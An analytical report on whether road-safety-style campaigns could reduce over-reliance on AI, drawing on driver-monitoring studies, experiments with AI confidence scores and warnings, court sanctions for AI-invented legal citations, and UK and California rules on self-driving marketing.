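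Reminders could extend the gains. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research in which inoculation gave modest protection that faded fairly quickly without reminders. Short videos worked as well as long ones, which makes repetition easier. But repetition helps only if the lesson works and people pay attention to it. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had just completed their compulsory annual training clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last done it more than a year earlier.

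### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Embedded phishing training achieved little, even though employees who click on a simulated phishing email usually find out immediately. A campaign about AI has a harder job, because people who accept a wrong answer from a chatbot often never find out, or find out too late to remember what made the answer convincing.

People can also judge a headline or an email partly by its source, because they can check the publisher's name or the sender's address without knowing anything about the subject. A chatbot's correct and incorrect answers come from the same source in the same confident style, so advice to check the source does not help users tell them apart. Users have to examine the content or compare it with something outside the chatbot.

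Suspicion also does less harm with email than with chatbots. An employee who doubts a genuine message can telephone the sender, while one click on a bad link may expose a hospital's records. That can justify a warning that makes staff warier of every message. Someone who rejects a chatbot's answer must find the answer another way.

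## What could take the place of enforcement

Road safety campaigns worked best when they warned drivers of upcoming police checks. Nobody checks how people use a chatbot, and trusting one too much is not illegal, so something else would have to replace patrols and breath tests. Companies can build checks into their products, courts can punish professionals who pass on false material, and governments can limit what companies claim about their systems.

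### How far the road safety analogy holds

The case for copying road safety campaigns assumes that people know in advance what they should do, that someone can see when they fail to do it, that they expect a penalty if they fail, and that a campaign can tell them about that penalty beforehand. Click It or Ticket met all four conditions, but campaigns about automation meet them only in part.

| Premise | Driver using driver assistance | Lawyer using AI for a court filing | Person asking a chatbot |
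|---|---|---|---|
| Known right act | Yes for watching the road, no for when to switch the system on | Yes: read every case you cite | No, it depends on the answer |
| Visible violation | To a sensor in the car, not to the police | Yes, if the judge or the other side looks the case up | No |
| Credible penalty | The car can withdraw the system | Fine, suspension or removal from the case | None, apart from the consequences of the mistake |
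| Something to publicise | The sensor and the lockout | Other lawyers' penalties | Nothing |

For drivers, the premises hold only for attention. Whether to use lane-keeping on a wet road with worn markings depends on the conditions, so monitoring the driver with a sensor cannot show whether the choice was right. The car could block lane-keeping there, but that would take the decision away from the driver instead of improving it.

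Lawyers are unusual because their mistakes appear in court records that their opponents have a strong reason to read. A doctor who accepts a wrong AI reading of a scan leaves no such record. Employers could check how their staff use AI, but Article 4 of the EU AI Act doesn't require them to achieve any particular result.

The analogy's first premise is false for ordinary chatbot users, and adding a penalty would not fix the analogy. Suppose an employer fined staff for every wrong chatbot answer they passed on, but not for the correct answers they rejected. The easiest way to avoid a fine would be to reject more answers, right or wrong, as the warned user in the worked example did. A penalty could improve calibration only if it applied to both kinds of error, which would require the employer to know which answers were right.

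### Driver monitoring

A driver monitor is the closest thing a car has to a breath test. A sensor detects whether the driver seems to be paying attention, and the car gives a warning if not. If the driver ignores the warnings, some cars stop and disable the system.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, studied how people adapt to such a monitor. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

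In 72 cases the driver responded too slowly and the alerts escalated. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout for the rest of the trip, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. A certain and immediate penalty evidently did not deter that driver.

The other drivers seemed to learn, as the rate of escalations fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks, although initial warnings became 26% more frequent. But in the seconds around each warning, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how to keep warnings from escalating, much as drivers learn where the speed cameras are. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned against teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

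The sensor was poor at telling attentive drivers from distracted ones. About half of the warnings went to people who had at least one hand on the wheel, while someone reading a phone could silence a warning by nudging the wheel. A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention. Even so, better reminders may not be enough. In another study that IIHS describes, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks, and some had a version with updated reminders. While the system was on, those drivers still spent more than 30% of their time on other activities, such as eating or using a phone. The groups were small and recruited differently, so comparing them cannot show whether the update helped.

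Neither study included drivers who used automation without a monitor, so neither measured how much worse drivers would have behaved without one. Crash data do not settle this either. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but the insurance claims behind part of that research do not record whether the system was on or how it monitored the driver.

Needless warnings annoy people, who may then stop using the system or look for a way around the monitor. But IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports a favourable view of a monitor that works whether or not any automation is on. Another approach is to keep drivers involved by letting them steer a little within the lane without switching the system off, as some cars do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of these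 cars were 40 to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers were self-reported, and people who choose different cars may differ in other ways.

### Confidence scores, answering first and warnings

A chatbot cannot easily detect whether its user is paying attention, but it can indicate when the user should. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time.

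In eight puzzles the confidence was well calibrated, with right advice labeled high confidence and wrong advice labeled low. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (CI 18 to 23) after they saw this advice. In seven puzzles the researchers reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by only 2 points (CI 0 to 4). People followed confident wrong advice more often, and when right advice came with low confidence, they mostly kept their own wrong answers.

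The 20 points are the combined gain from advice and label, because nobody received the advice without a label. The calibrated labels were also more reliable than real ones could be. High confidence always meant a right answer in these eight puzzles, whereas a perfectly calibrated real system is still wrong one time in five when it is 80% confident. The experiment is therefore better evidence that misleading confidence does harm than that honest confidence adds 20 points.

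People seldom notice that a system's confidence is misleading. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised this, and their rate of misuse was 41%, compared with 28% for those with the well-calibrated AI. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points with the well-calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

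In a second experiment, Li and colleagues taught another 126 people during practice whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and told them after each task whether they had been right. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. People misused the overconfident AI less, but they also came to distrust its predictions and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly. The researchers assigned people at random within each experiment but not between the two, which weakens comparisons between them. Still, the result matches that of the general warning in the worked example, even though this lesson was specific and accurate and came with feedback. Correcting the AI's confidence seems to work better than teaching people to allow for its errors.

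Another check makes users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. People who have already thought about a question may be more likely to notice a bad answer. The two experiments on confidence cannot test this, because everyone in them answered first. Berger and colleagues found that people who had already reached a different answer seldom switched to correct advice, so asking everyone to answer first might reduce over-reliance by making people attached to their own mistakes. A trial would need to measure both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

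Fixed warnings are the easiest check to add and apparently the weakest. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimated at each step how much users trusted it and how much they should. It based its estimate of users' trust mostly on whether they accepted its answers. When a user's estimated trust was higher than it should have been, the chatbot displayed a message asking them to check the output because the system could make mistakes. Estimated trust did not change on 21 of the 26 steps where this message was the only intervention.

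By design, the chatbot showed no warning when it judged trust to be well calibrated. Estimated trust stayed the same in 19 of 29 such cases, so it changed at least as often without a warning as with one. The study had only 15 participants, and the researchers say that it was not meant to establish causes. The chatbot's estimate of its own reliability also started from a general benchmark score, so it may have warned some people who did not trust it too much. More worryingly, users' estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws that the researchers introduced, and a warning to check something does little for people who cannot see what is wrong.

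### Penalties for invented citations

Lawyers are the best test of whether penalties and publicity can replace traffic police. In June 2023 a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became famous and publicised a simple rule that was already binding, that lawyers must read what they cite.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that the database's American cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and then increased much faster.

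| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July | 2026 at that pace for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 | about 1,170 |
| By lawyers | 208 | 256 | about 450 |
| By people representing themselves | 308 | 405 | about 710 |
| Fines | 97 | 58 | about 100 |
| Referrals to disciplinary bodies | 59 | 21 | about 40 |

The number of cases did not fall after the publicity. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal software company Vaquill, counts 361 American decisions involving lawyers from the start of 2026 to 10 October. Together with Langham's figure, that implies about 1.2 a day until late July and 1.4 a day afterwards, though some of the later additions may be older decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a similar worldwide count of 2,203 by October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

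More cases do not prove that the penalties failed. Many more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so the share of AI-assisted filings that contain them could have fallen while the total rose. The failure rate in breath tests was hard to interpret for a similar reason. The tools have not steadily improved either. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1.

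People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because they have no licence to lose and probably don't follow the legal press. If the threat to lawyers' careers were working, cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than cases involving people who represent themselves. At the 2026 pace, cases involving lawyers would reach 2.2 times the 2025 number, and the others 2.3 times. The difference is negligible, although lawyers may have taken up AI faster, which could hide an effect.

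Deterrence theory, which holds that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, suggests one reason for the disappointing result. About 19% of the American cases in 2025 led to a fine, most often of $1,000 to $5,000, and the count includes only cases that someone noticed and a court wrote about. Courts have responded mainly by raising the penalties. In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". In June another suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

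Penalties can also lead people to hide mistakes. Vaquill describes a lawyer who told a court three times that AI "was not used" before admitting that it might have been. In another case, lawyers deleted the invented citations from their briefs but left the legal claims those citations had supposedly supported. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who removed the quotation marks after his quotations were found to be false. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. These examples include only people who were caught, so they don't show how many others began to check their citations.

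Courts have tried to encourage honesty by giving lighter penalties to people who admit what they did than to those who conceal it. One court told a lawyer that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. This would not add a new duty, but it would remind people of an existing one when they sign.

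The objection that penalties teach avoidance instead of judgement matters less for citations than for other uses of AI, because a lawyer who reads every cited case does not need to judge how reliable the chatbot is. The penalty enforces a rule that is always right to follow, like wearing a seat belt, and leaves lawyers free to use AI for drafting. It does not help with subtler errors, such as accepting a weak argument that rests on real cases.

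Automatic checking would make detection more certain. Liu and colleagues tested systems that look for false citations, and their best one, built on GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors they had planted. But its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55%, implying that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Newer models may do better, but courts that relied on this one would have the same trouble as Tesla's steering sensor unless a person checked each flag.

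### Rules on names and advertising

Drivers and chatbot users form expectations from what companies tell them, so governments can also regulate those companies. The AutonoDrive experiment suggested that an optimistic name and description can lead drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for longer.

Britain has gone furthest, with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets the government reserve certain words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the eight terms: automated, automated driving, autonomous, autonomous driving, drive autonomously, drive itself, driverless and self-driving. "Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only as descriptions of the whole vehicle, so a company may still sell "autonomous emergency braking". Offenders face an unlimited fine, up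 to two years in prison, or both.

"Autopilot" is not on the list, but a second offence covers any communication likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. Both offences take effect on 7 January 2027. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that the period for objections to the list ended on 17 October.

California reached a similar result through a single case, but slowly. Tesla began the disputed advertising in May 2021, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) didn't bring its case until November 2023. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The department gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. California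 DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported in February that Tesla had complied. Tesla had already renamed the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla had also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) points out that this steered owners towards the supervised system, which Tesla was moving to a $99 monthly subscription. The case therefore left more drivers with a reason to buy a product whose name still contains a term on the British list.

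These rules meet the conditions for deterrence better than any rule for users could, because advertisements are public and the companies that pay for them are easy to find. But nobody has data yet on whether the rules change how people drive. Britain's law takes effect in January 2027, so researchers could ask the same drivers before and after that date what they think their cars can do, and do the same in a country without such a law. A new name will not stop drivers from forming their own impression of a car that usually steers well, so the effect may be small among existing owners and larger among new buyers.

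### Whether a campaign adds anything to such measures

One small experiment suggests that teaching can still help drivers who already have a monitor. In DeGuzman's simulator, where every driver had one, the video on the driver's responsibility reduced long glances at the tablet. Li and colleagues' experiments on AI were less encouraging. Teaching people about the AI's confidence did not significantly change their trust when that confidence was accurate, and when it was inaccurate, teaching replaced one error with another. Neither study can separate the effects of the check, the teaching, and the combination of the two.

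A factorial trial could separate the effects of confidence scores and lessons by assigning each independently. Some chatbot users would get the scores, some a lesson, some both and some neither. The formula that separates the effects of policing and publicity, a + bE + cP + dEP, could then be applied to users' errors, with E standing for the scores and P for the lesson. A campaigner would want to know whether c + d differs from zero, since that sum is the lesson's effect on people who already have the scores.

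Suppose that over-reliance, the share of wrong answers people accept, is 50% with neither measure, 40% with the scores alone and 45% with the lesson alone. If the effects simply add up, it should be 35% with both. If it is 40%, the lesson adds nothing for people who already have the scores, though it helps people who don't. If it is 25%, each measure makes the other work better, as publicity and ticketing seemed to do for seat belts.

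The trial would have to be fairly large. If people's rates of over-reliance have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point effect of the lesson among people with the scores requires about 390 people in each of two groups, at the usual 80% power. Detecting a 5-point interaction requires about 780 in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 people. A smaller trial could easily miss an interaction, and its organisers could wrongly conclude that the two measures work independently.

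The test should include right and wrong answers in known proportions, so that evaluators can calculate over-reliance, under-reliance and d′ for each group. Since the effects of lessons on false news faded within weeks, evaluators should repeat the test after three months with new questions. They could also try two lessons, one about AI's limits in general and one that explains what a low score means and what to do about it. The second lesson would tell users about the check, just as Click It or Ticket told drivers about the tickets rather than the danger.

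It would be wrong to take the monitor away from some drivers for a trial. A carmaker that ran the year-long trial of lessons for new buyers could instead compare its standard monitor with a stricter one, both with and without the lesson, and also record lockouts. A mass media campaign is harder to test because everyone in a city may see the advertisements. Researchers would have to assign whole regions at random, and with only a handful of regions in each group, differences between them could easily hide the campaign's effect.
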